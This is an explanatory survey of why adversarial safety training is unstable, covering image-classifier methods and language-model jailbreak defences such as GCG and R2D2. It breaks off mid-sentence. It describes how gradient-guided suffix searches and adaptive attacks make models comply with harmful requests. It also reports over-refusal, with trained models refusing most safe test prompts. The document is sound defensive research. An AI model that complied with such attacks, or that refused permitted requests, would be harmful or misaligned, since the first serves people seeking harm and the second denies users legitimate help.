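# Instability in adversarial safety training, and the methods designed to avoid it

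## What adversarial training does, and four meanings of "unstable"

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool or misuse. A search procedure looks for inputs on which the model fails, the developer trains the model to behave well on them, and then the search repeats on the updated model. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where a failure is a wrong label, and later applied it to large language models, where a failure is usually a response that helps with a request the model should refuse. The method has a reputation for instability, but people use "unstable" for at least four different complaints, and telling them apart requires some detail about what the training does.

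Developers usually make a language model safe through safety fine-tuning. They start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the refusal becomes the likely reply. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the practice as widely adopted in industry. Because the model has trained on one fixed list of requests, it may still give a helpful answer to a harmful request in an unfamiliar form.

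### The minimax problem

Adversarial training puts a search in place of the fixed list. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as a minimax problem for image classifiers. In notation suited to language models it reads:

min over θ of E over x∼D [ max over x̃ in A(x) of L(θ, x̃) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, D is the distribution of harmful requests, x is one request from D, and E is the average over such requests. A(x) is the set of modified versions of x that the attacker may use, such as x with extra text at the end, and x̃ is one of those versions. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model with weights θ behaves worse on x̃. The inner problem is to find the allowed version of each request that gives the highest loss. The outer problem is to update the weights to make the average of those highest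 losses as small as possible.

In the image version, an attack adds a small perturbation to a picture, and L measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the counterpart for language models, in which L is the probability that the model's response to x̃ complies with the harmful request.

In a typical round of training, developers take a batch of harmful requests, run one or more attack searches against the current model, and keep the modified prompts that draw a harmful response. They pair each modified prompt, x̃, with a refusal, ȳ, and use gradient descent to lower −Σ log π(ȳ_t | x̃, ȳ_<t), where π is the probability that the model assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the refusal, given the modified prompt and the refusal so far. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss applied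 to attack prompts. Developers usually mix in harmless prompts as well, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. They then search for new attacks, because the old ones were found against the model as it was before the update.

The formula does not show that the search and the update have different objectives. The search maximises compliance, while the update minimises the loss on one prescribed refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the two typically use the same loss in standard adversarial training, then proposes a scheme in which they use different losses. When the objectives differ, a falling training loss is weaker evidence of falling risk than it would be for a classifier.

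### Why the training signal keeps moving

When the dataset is fixed, the loss is a fixed function of the weights, and training gradually lowers it. But in adversarial training, each update changes which examples the next search will find.

Every practical attack also only approximates the search, because finding the true worst perturbation is NP-hard even for images, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). The usual approximation for images is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps to raise the loss while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size. Text is discrete, and the search takes more computation. Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluated about 228,000 attack attempts per training iteration for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. A poor approximation can also stop gradient descent.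 *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a non-optimal answer to the inner problem gives an update direction of exactly zero.

The gradient in adversarial training can also jump, because a tiny change in the weights can make a quite different input the worst attack. On a fixed dataset with a smooth loss, the gradients at two settings of the weights differ by at most a constant times the distance between the settings, so the difference vanishes as the settings approach each other. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that the bound for adversarial training has an extra term, 2εC, which does not shrink with distance. Here ε is the permitted size of the perturbation, and C measures how strongly the gradient depends on the input.

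### Two attacks and one weight

A model with a single weight, θ, can show the jump. Suppose only two attacks exist, one with loss 1 + θ and the other with loss 1 − θ. The worst-case loss is then 1 + |θ|, whose graph is a V with its lowest point at θ = 0.

Suppose the weight θ starts at 0.05 and each update trains only on the worse attack, with a step of 0.1. At 0.05 the worse attack has loss 1 + θ, whose slope is +1, so the update subtracts 0.1 and moves θ to −0.05. There the worse attack has loss 1 − θ, whose slope is −1, so the update adds 0.1 and returns θ to 0.05. The weight alternates between these two values forever. Each update lowers the loss on the attack it trains on from 1.05 to 0.95 but raises the loss on the other from 0.95 to 1.05, so the worst-case loss stays at 1.05.

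Replacing the maximum with a log-sum-exp, τ log[exp((1+θ)/τ) + exp((1−θ)/τ)], with the temperature τ set to 0.5, makes both attacks count, the worse one more heavily. The slope of this blend is tanh(2θ), which is about 2θ near zero, so a step size of 0.1 removes about a fifth of θ each time. The weight falls from 0.050 to 0.040, 0.032, 0.026 and on towards zero. However, the blend overstates the true maximum by up to τ log 2, about 0.35 here, and if the temperature drops below 0.05, the curve near zero becomes so steep that a step size of 0.1 overshoots and the bouncing comes back.

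The example also exposes a gap in the usual justification for the method. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which, roughly, lets one compute the gradient of a maximum by finding the maximiser and taking the gradient there. When several attacks tie, the theorem, as stated in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), gives a set of possible slopes consisting of every weighted average of the tied gradients. At θ = 0 that set runs from −1 to +1. It contains the right answer, 0, but a program that picks one of the tied attacks gets −1 or +1, and any step it then takes, however small, goes uphill.

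In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) supported this kind of worry with a counterexample to a corollary in the Mądry paper. They showed that a gradient step computed at an optimal adversarial example may increase the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) raises the same concern about text classifiers. The remedy from Latorre and colleagues combines the gradients of several adversarial examples instead of using one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training. They also report that PGD training still performs better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, two very common components, and that current theory cannot explain why.

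Liu and colleagues sketch such a kink for a standard classification loss, log(1 + exp(θx)), at x = 1. If an attacker may shift x by up to ε, the worst input is 1 + ε for positive θ and 1 − ε for negative θ, so the slope at θ = 0 jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. For ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, which is a sharp bend but still downhill in the same direction on both sides. For ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, and the bend becomes a trough like the V above. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) shows that, for linear regression, training against several types of attack at once makes things worse because the combined loss has the kinks of every type. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found drastic rises in the loss after minor changes to the weights of a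 real image network under attacks that alter only a few pixels.

Still, a kink is only a reason to look for oscillation. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the adversarial loss can be locally smooth, depending on the constraints on the attack. Mądry and colleagues knew that the conditions of Danskin's theorem did not hold for their networks, trained them anyway, and saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily.

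### Four things people mean by "unstable"

The bouncing weight is an example of oscillation within a run, which is probably what most readers picture as instability. Divergence, where the loss keeps growing instead of swinging, belongs in the same category because both show up in a single training curve. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker model alongside the defended one, and reports pronounced fluctuations for one reinforcement-learning variant of its method and steady curves for two others. Oscillation may do little harm. The bouncing weight's loss, for example, stays within 0.05 of the best achievable.

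A different problem is that the generated attacks can become less varied while the training curve still looks good. Suppose the search in the two-attack example gets stuck and only ever returns the attack with loss 1 + θ. Starting from θ = 0.05, ten updates lower θ steadily to −0.95, and the recorded loss falls from 1.05 to 0.05. The loss of the other attack, which the search never returns, rises to 1.95. Detecting this problem requires examining the attacks themselves. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) measures their variety by turning each attack prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and averaging the cosine similarity between pairs, where a lower average means more variety. Prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given response, averaged 0.178, well below those from two standard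 attack methods.

People also call a method unstable when the same recipe gives different results from run to run. The difference usually comes from the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. If the bouncing weight starts at 0.02 rather than 0.05, it alternates between 0.02 and −0.08 instead, so the final worst-case loss is 1.02 or 1.08 depending on when training stops. Measuring this spread requires repeated runs, because even a smooth curve from a single run doesn't show it.

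Sensitivity to settings concerns choices the developer makes deliberately, such as the learning rate or the permitted size of an attack. In the example, cutting the step from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the weight within 0.01 of the minimum. Liu and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a separate problem, and say one advantage of their training schedule is that it depends much less on the learning rate. A method can give nearly identical results on every seed at one learning rate and fail at double that rate.

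So evidence for one kind of instability is not evidence for another, and a good final score does not show whether any of them is present. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) reports, for reinforcement learning and for language-model training in general, that the models with the best final performance are often exceptionally fragile to small disturbances during training.

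### What an attack success rate leaves out

The standard score for a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that draw a harmful response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of ASRs do not support the conclusions people draw from them. An ASR depends on who or what judges whether a response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a keyword match or another language model, and each can only approximate the real criterion. The ASR also depends on the choice of requests and attacks, and on the method of counting. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the ASR for single attempts is 1%, but if a request counts as broken when any of 100 attempts succeeds, the ASR is 63%.

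A low ASR also means little unless the attacks were adaptive, meaning designed or optimised against the particular defended model. Paulus and colleagues tested their trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, with both stored and adaptive attacks. Its ASR was 4.7% on stored adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With fresh attacks on the model, the ASR was 7.2% and 10.0% for two methods that write readable prompts, and 25.3% for a gradient-guided search that needs access to the weights and produces unreadable text. Their training method does not aim to stop this last type of attack. The stored and fresh tests do not use identical prompts, so the gap is only indicative.

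The gap can be much larger. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Several defences with low ASRs on fixed attacks had ASRs of up to 50% under adaptive ones, though on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats this pattern as well established, so with one declared exception it tests defences only against adversaries who know which defences they face. Even an adaptive ASR of zero means only that the search did not find a successful attack. Different randomness or a longer search might find one, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues say of their own zeros.

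A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, but it also over-refuses, meaning that it refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast a question about how to shoot someone with a question about where to shoot a good photo. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traces the confusion to the training data, where harmful requests also contain innocent words and phrases that the model comes to associate with refusal too. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) discusses, test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that contain risky-looking language.

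Akhondzadeh and colleagues report the most extreme case. After three rounds of adversarial fine-tuning on refusals, no attack succeeded on the harmful behaviours used in training, but the model answered only 9 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (3.6%), compared with 200 for the original Llama model. Their own method is less severe but also makes the model refuse safe prompts. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, at least one attack could break 14% of harmful requests, compared with 44% under the defence by Hu and colleagues. The model answered 31% of safe prompts, compared with 50% under Hu and colleagues' defence and 84% with no defence.

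## Image classifiers, 2014–2020: the first training failures and their remedies

### From one gradient step to many

The earliest attack in wide use for adversarial training takes a single gradient step. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, and FGSM sets the change, δ, to

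δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were linear in the image within the permitted range, the resulting image would have the highest loss possible in that range.

PGD, which Mądry and colleagues built into training in 2017, takes K smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

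δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(θ, x + δ)), −ε, ε)

The clip operation cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. The search often starts from a random δ. It recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss.

Each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. An ordinary update needs one of each, so adversarial training with K attack steps needs K + 1 of each per update, or two for FGSM and eleven for ten-step PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) put the training time of Mądry's seven-step code on CIFAR-10 at almost 83 hours on their hardware.

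### Gradient masking

A model can also resist PGD without being robust. PGD searches for damaging inputs by climbing the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient useless stops the search even though those inputs still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many published defences depended on it and, according to *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), defeated them.

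One symptom is that an attack without access to gradients succeeds more often than PGD, although it has less information. Another check is exact verification, which does not rely on searching for a successful attack. Wong and colleagues used it on small networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to calculate the share of test images that no permitted perturbation could make the network misclassify. At ε = 0.1, this share was 96.7% for a network trained with PGD and 96.8% for one trained with a version of FGSM. Exact verification was too slow for their larger networks, so they had to rely on attacks for those.

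### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers returned to FGSM, which by then had a poor reputation, because PGD required so much computation. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. After training with plain FGSM, the network correctly classified 85.18% of ordinary test images and 0.00% of images under a 50-step PGD attack.

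The network was fairly robust earlier in the run, but then lost its robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training before the drop preserved a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of 38.86%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy under both attacks during one such collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for a large improvement. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same failure with a different single-step attack.

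Small changes in settings could trigger the failure. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random perturbation, a step of 10/255 gave 46.06% robust accuracy and a step of 16/255 gave zero. Results also varied with the random seed. An older randomised version of FGSM, which they ran on MNIST with ten seeds, had a robust accuracy of 34.58 ± 36.06%, which suggests that some runs kept much of their robustness while others lost nearly all of it. Their own version, with a larger random start and a larger step, scored 86.21 ± 0.75%.

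### Why a single step stops working

In an image with one pixel, suppose the attacker can shift that pixel by any δ between −1 and 1. If the loss is 1 + sin(πδ/2), it rises all the way to δ = 1, so FGSM jumps there and finds the maximum, 2. If the loss is instead 1 + sin(3πδ/2), the slope at δ = 0 is still positive and FGSM still jumps to δ = 1, but the loss there is 0. The maximum is still 2, at δ = 1/3 and δ = −1, and FGSM misses both. PGD with steps of 0.1 climbs from 0 to about δ = 1/3, where the loss is close to 2.

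Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at δ = 1. It can do this by lowering the whole loss curve, which makes the model robust, or by bending the curve, which only makes the attack miss perturbations that still raise the loss. The second outcome is called gradient masking, and *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes catastrophic overfitting as a form of it. This is consistent with what Wong and colleagues found when they ran PGD on collapsed networks. The resulting perturbations tended to lie between zero and the edge of the permitted range, whereas on a healthy network they clustered near the edge.

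Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image x and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy x + η. With one pixel, the cosine is +1 where the two slopes have the same sign and −1 where they have opposite signs. The gentle curve above has an alignment of 1. On the bent curve, the signs agree only within 1/3 of the centre, so the alignment is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

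Alignment in their CIFAR-10 network started at 0.85 with random weights, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first. It later dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. A network with a single layer of four filters collapsed in the same way, so depth is not the cause. One of its filters had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

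### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues' remedy was the random start, with a step of 1.25ε. Combined with a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, it trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes. PGD with the same schedule and arithmetic took 17.5 minutes, so the faster attack accounts for less than a threefold speedup. Most of the reduction from 83 hours came from the other changes, including a different network.

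They thought the random start helped because it made the training attacks more varied. FGSM started from zero only produces perturbations at the corners of the permitted range, where every pixel value changes by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing PGD's perturbations to the corners as well. Robust accuracy hardly changed (50.64 ± 0.23%, against 50.48 ± 0.20% for normal PGD, over five seeds), so variety of that kind was not necessary.

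Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With ε = 8/255 and the recommended step, the typical change per pixel value is about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35 ± 0.48% robust accuracy, about the same as the 45.60 ± 0.19% with random starts. Both sets of runs used early stopping. The random start raised the largest workable ε only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again.

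They therefore trained against the bending directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η))]

The penalty is zero when the gradients at x and x + η point the same way. The weight λ sets its strength. *SORA* (2026), which tries to improve single-step training, uses λ = 0.2 in its comparison runs. With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any ε that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried, up to 32/255.

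Training this way takes three times as long as with FGSM, because it must differentiate through a gradient. By the count of passes above, each update takes roughly as much compute as six ordinary ones, or about half as much as ten-step PGD. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients halved the training time and worked better. They then found that they could drop the alignment and simply add noise to the image before the attack.

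The CIFAR-10 account does not fully hold for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse there at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what they had seen on smaller datasets. They were unable to repeat the ImageNet runs over several seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

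### Robust overfitting

PGD training avoids the sudden collapse in most settings, but it has a slower failure of its own. Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust test error, the share of unseen images that the network misclassifies under attack. It reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and found it on every dataset they tried:

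| Dataset | Permitted change per pixel value | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The final errors are averages over the last five epochs of training, not over repeated runs. The reported spread for ImageNet is ±8.87 points, so the network's robustness was still varying widely from one epoch to the next.

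Catastrophic and robust overfitting need different remedies. After a catastrophic collapse, the training attack no longer finds damaging perturbations, and the network has no robustness to PGD even on its training images. In robust overfitting, the attack still works and the network resists it on the training images, but this resistance carries over less and less to new images. GradAlign does not help with robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with it for more than 30 epochs slightly reduced robustness on test images.

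Rice and colleagues found that early stopping was the most effective single remedy. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. On a ResNet-18, this gave 46.9% robust test error, compared with 46.7% for the best version chosen with hindsight. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove the overfitting, and neither did two common ways of altering the training images, which ended at 48.8% and 49.1%. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping did clearly better, at 40.2%. Without early stopping, the error with extra images averaged 47.1% and varied widely between epochs.

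Rice and colleagues also concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training, which cast doubt on several years of reported progress. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 42.3% robust error, slightly better than the 43.4% that a newer method, TRADES, had reported for the same kind of network and the same attack. They chose the version of the PGD-trained network that did best on the test set, which makes its reported error a little too low, but they found that TRADES's published result relied on the same kind of selection.

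### TRADES: penalising a change of output

TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), changes what the worst case means. PGD training asks for the correct label on the perturbed image. TRADES asks for the correct label on the original image, and separately for the same output on the perturbed one. Its loss for an image x with label y is

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

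Here f(x) gives the network's probability for each label, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move further apart. A larger β makes the network more robust but somewhat reduces its ordinary accuracy.

The method still needs a multi-step search, and the earlier failures also occurred with it. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, later found that it also produced gradient masking, depending on the seed. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 ten times with each combination of settings and counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 percentage points above its accuracy under Square Attack,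 which uses no gradients. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6.

Accuracy under ten-step PGD, the usual check, can be higher for the less robust of two networks. Two of their networks were trained with identical settings but different seeds, and one became unstable. The unstable network scored higher under PGD, 28.7% against 24.4%, but lower under AutoAttack, a stronger battery of four attacks, 10.4% against 20.3%.

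Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to TRADES's search, because the search pushes the two outputs apart, the update pulls them together, and neither step uses the label. In one unstable run, the gradient of the KL term spiked when the instability began, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Some runs recovered without help. For the others, they propose monitoring how well the attack converges and adding random noise to the images when it stops converging.

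### SMART and R3F: from a search to random noise

Researchers soon applied the TRADES penalty to language models for a different purpose, to make fine-tuning steadier and more accurate. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on a small dataset often gave different results from seed to seed. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) penalized the largest change in output that a tiny perturbation can cause. Since text is discrete, it perturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words inside the model. (Later safety methods perturb deeper activations too.) A second penalty kept each update from moving the model's outputs far from their recent values.

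SMART's search already took very little computation, with just one gradient step from small random noise. With the paper's settings, that step can be up to a hundred times the permitted radius, so clipping puts any coordinate with a sizeable gradient at the edge, much as FGSM does. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, SMART raised the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, from 63.5% to 71.2%. On MNLI, a far larger dataset for a similar task, the gain was about one point.

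Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the search entirely. Their method, R3F, minimises

L(θ) + λ · KL_S(f(x) ‖ f(x + z)), with z drawn from N(0, σ²I) or U(−σ, σ)

where L is the ordinary task loss, x is the embedded text, f(x) is the model's output probabilities, and KL_S is the KL divergence taken in both directions and added. The perturbation z is random noise from a normal or a uniform distribution, with σ = 0.00001. No step looks for the worst z, so the inner maximisation has gone. A variant, R4F, also limits how sharply the model's final layer can respond to a change.

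R3F needs two forward passes and one backward pass per update. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, R3F uses a third more compute and SMART with one search step uses twice as much.

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" reports results from fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large, a stronger successor to BERT, on tasks from the GLUE benchmark with ten seeds each. On CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar, R3F's best run scored 71.2, compared with 69.4 for ordinary fine-tuning with improved settings. The paper plots the spread across seeds for three tasks but gives no standard deviations, so the only numerical measure of spread is the gap between the best and median runs. On MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, standard fine-tuning had a best score of 89.1 and a median of 84.4, a gap of 4.7 points. The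 gap fell to 2.0 points with the improved settings (91.1 and 89.1) and to 0.4 with R3F (91.6 and 91.2). On SST-2, a sentiment task, however, ordinary fine-tuning with the improved settings had a higher median than either R3F or R4F.

These results support using random noise to steady fine-tuning. They are not evidence that noise can replace a search for the worst perturbation when someone is attacking the model, because the benchmarks contain no attacker. If the loss is locally linear, with gradients of the same size for all d input values, and each value can change by at most ε, the worst perturbation raises the loss in proportion to dε. Uniform random noise typically changes it in proportion to ε√(d/3). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the worst perturbation has about 96 times the typical effect of noise, and a model can be steady under such noise but still fail badly under attack.

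### What PGD training costs in 2026

Work on images has continued to reduce the computation needed for the search. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, ran PGD on only 20–30% of each batch and trained on the remaining images unchanged. Their method alters each image in a way that preserves its label, such as flipping or shifting it, and divides the change in the network's output by the change in the image. It then attacks the images with the highest ratios.

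Asante and colleagues got 38.49 ± 0.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack when they perturbed 20% of each training batch, compared with 36.09 ± 0.28% when they perturbed every image, over three runs. However, the second figure is a weak baseline for full PGD training. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 50.48% with full PGD training on a similar network, under a stronger version of the attack. The selective method may therefore outperform only undertrained PGD training. Asante and colleagues also tested only with PGD, so gradient masking could explain their result.

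The reduction in training time varies by dataset. Running ten PGD steps on a fifth of the images should cut the number of passes to about a third, including those used to score the images. On CIFAR-10, training time fell only from 18.7 to 16.1 minutes, while ordinary training took 3.3. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes, but that comparison is odd because full PGD took twice as long as on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have the same number of images of the same size. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 100,000 training images, it fell from 230 to 114 minutes, compared with 65 for ordinary training.

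## Language models, 2022–2024: training on searched-for prompts

### Why text makes the search harder

SMART and R3F perturb a model's embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot can only type, so safety researchers began by training on adversarial text. PGD does not work directly on text because it makes small continuous changes to its input, and a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

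The gradient can still suggest which tokens to swap. If E(a) is the embedding of the current token and E(b) that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by roughly

(E(b) − E(a)) · g

where g is the gradient of the loss at E(a). This estimate is only reliable for short moves, and a swap is often a long one. Suppose embeddings are single numbers and the attacker wants to make (e − 1)² as small as possible. The current token is at e = 0, where the slope is −2, and the possible replacements are at 1 and 3. The estimated changes are −2 and −6, which favours the token at 3. But that swap raises the loss from 1 to 4, while the swap to the token at 1 lowers it to 0. The search therefore has to run the model on each promising candidate.

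Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is a widely used search of this kind. It adds a short suffix to a harmful request, uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps in the suffix, runs the model on each shortlisted version, keeps the best and repeats. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 has more than 10⁸⁹ possible versions, so any search can try only a tiny fraction of them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which still uses GCG as one of its three test attacks, counts 128 candidate evaluations per step, plus a gradient calculation that takes about as much compute as three more evaluations. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to produce one adversarial prompt for a seven-billion-parameter model.

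*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) calls the discrete nature of text only a temporary roadblock for attackers. It hinders training more, because an attacker may need only one working prompt, while a developer needs thousands and must find new ones as the model changes.

Text also has no counterpart to the small ε that ensures an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Changing two words can turn a question about killing a Linux process into one about murder. A person or another model therefore has to check that an edited prompt still asks for the same harmful thing. GCG mostly avoids this problem by editing only the suffix and leaving the request unchanged, but this means it finds only attacks of that form. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the aim of training also changes. For images, adversarial training makes the output insensitive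 to small changes in the input, whereas for language models it tries to rule out certain outputs for every possible input.

### Human adversaries and the injury classifier, 2022

Before GCG existed, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues paid people to search for adversarial examples in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted methods for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. They used a story in which a character gets hurt as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was above a threshold. The team adversarially trained only the classifier, and counted any injurious sentence that got through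 as a failure.

Training had three rounds. Contractors first handwrote examples that the classifier wrongly passed. GPT-3 then paraphrased these examples to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and ranked replacements by how much they lowered the classifier's score. This is much the same gradient-and-swap search as GCG, except that a person chose the swaps and checked the meaning. Checking the meaning mattered because human labellers judged only 46% of the handwritten training examples injurious, even though the writers were supposed to submit only examples they believed were injurious.

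Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes (95% confidence interval 12–14) to 26 (24–29). Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes (16–24) to 44 (31–67). Adversarial training did not worsen ordinary performance. The classifier's threshold was very strict, at about a 0.2% estimated probability of injury, and every version rejected around a quarter of harmless sentences. This mattered little in this task because the generator could produce another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be far more annoying.

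However, on ordinary, non-adversarial text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences both before and after adversarial training. These counts are too small to rule out a modest change in either direction. About four months later, Daniel Ziegler (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that its original announcement had been too positive. Using the tool, a colleague had taken about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The trained classifier passed it, giving it a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

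Ziegler's post gives several explanations. The contractors' instructions rewarded low classifier scores, so they mostly submitted borderline cases, and the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. Many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it, because the team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the attack examples, without becoming more robust elsewhere. The models were small and are now long out of date, and he thought better execution might have given a different result. The suspicion about telltale signs has held up better than the numerical results, and the same concern arose again when researchers automated the search.

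### R2D2: keeping the attacks between updates

Running GCG from scratch for every training batch would take too much compute. Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), instead keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts throughout training, each with a target string, the harmful response that the attack tries to draw out. At each update, R2D2 picks 8 prompts from the pool at random, runs 5 more GCG steps on each against the current model, updates the model on the results, and returns the improved prompts to the pool. Every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The idea of carrying attacks over from one batch to the next came from work on reducing the compute needed for adversarial training on images.

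The update adds three losses, where f(s | x) is the probability that the model gives to the string s after the prompt x:

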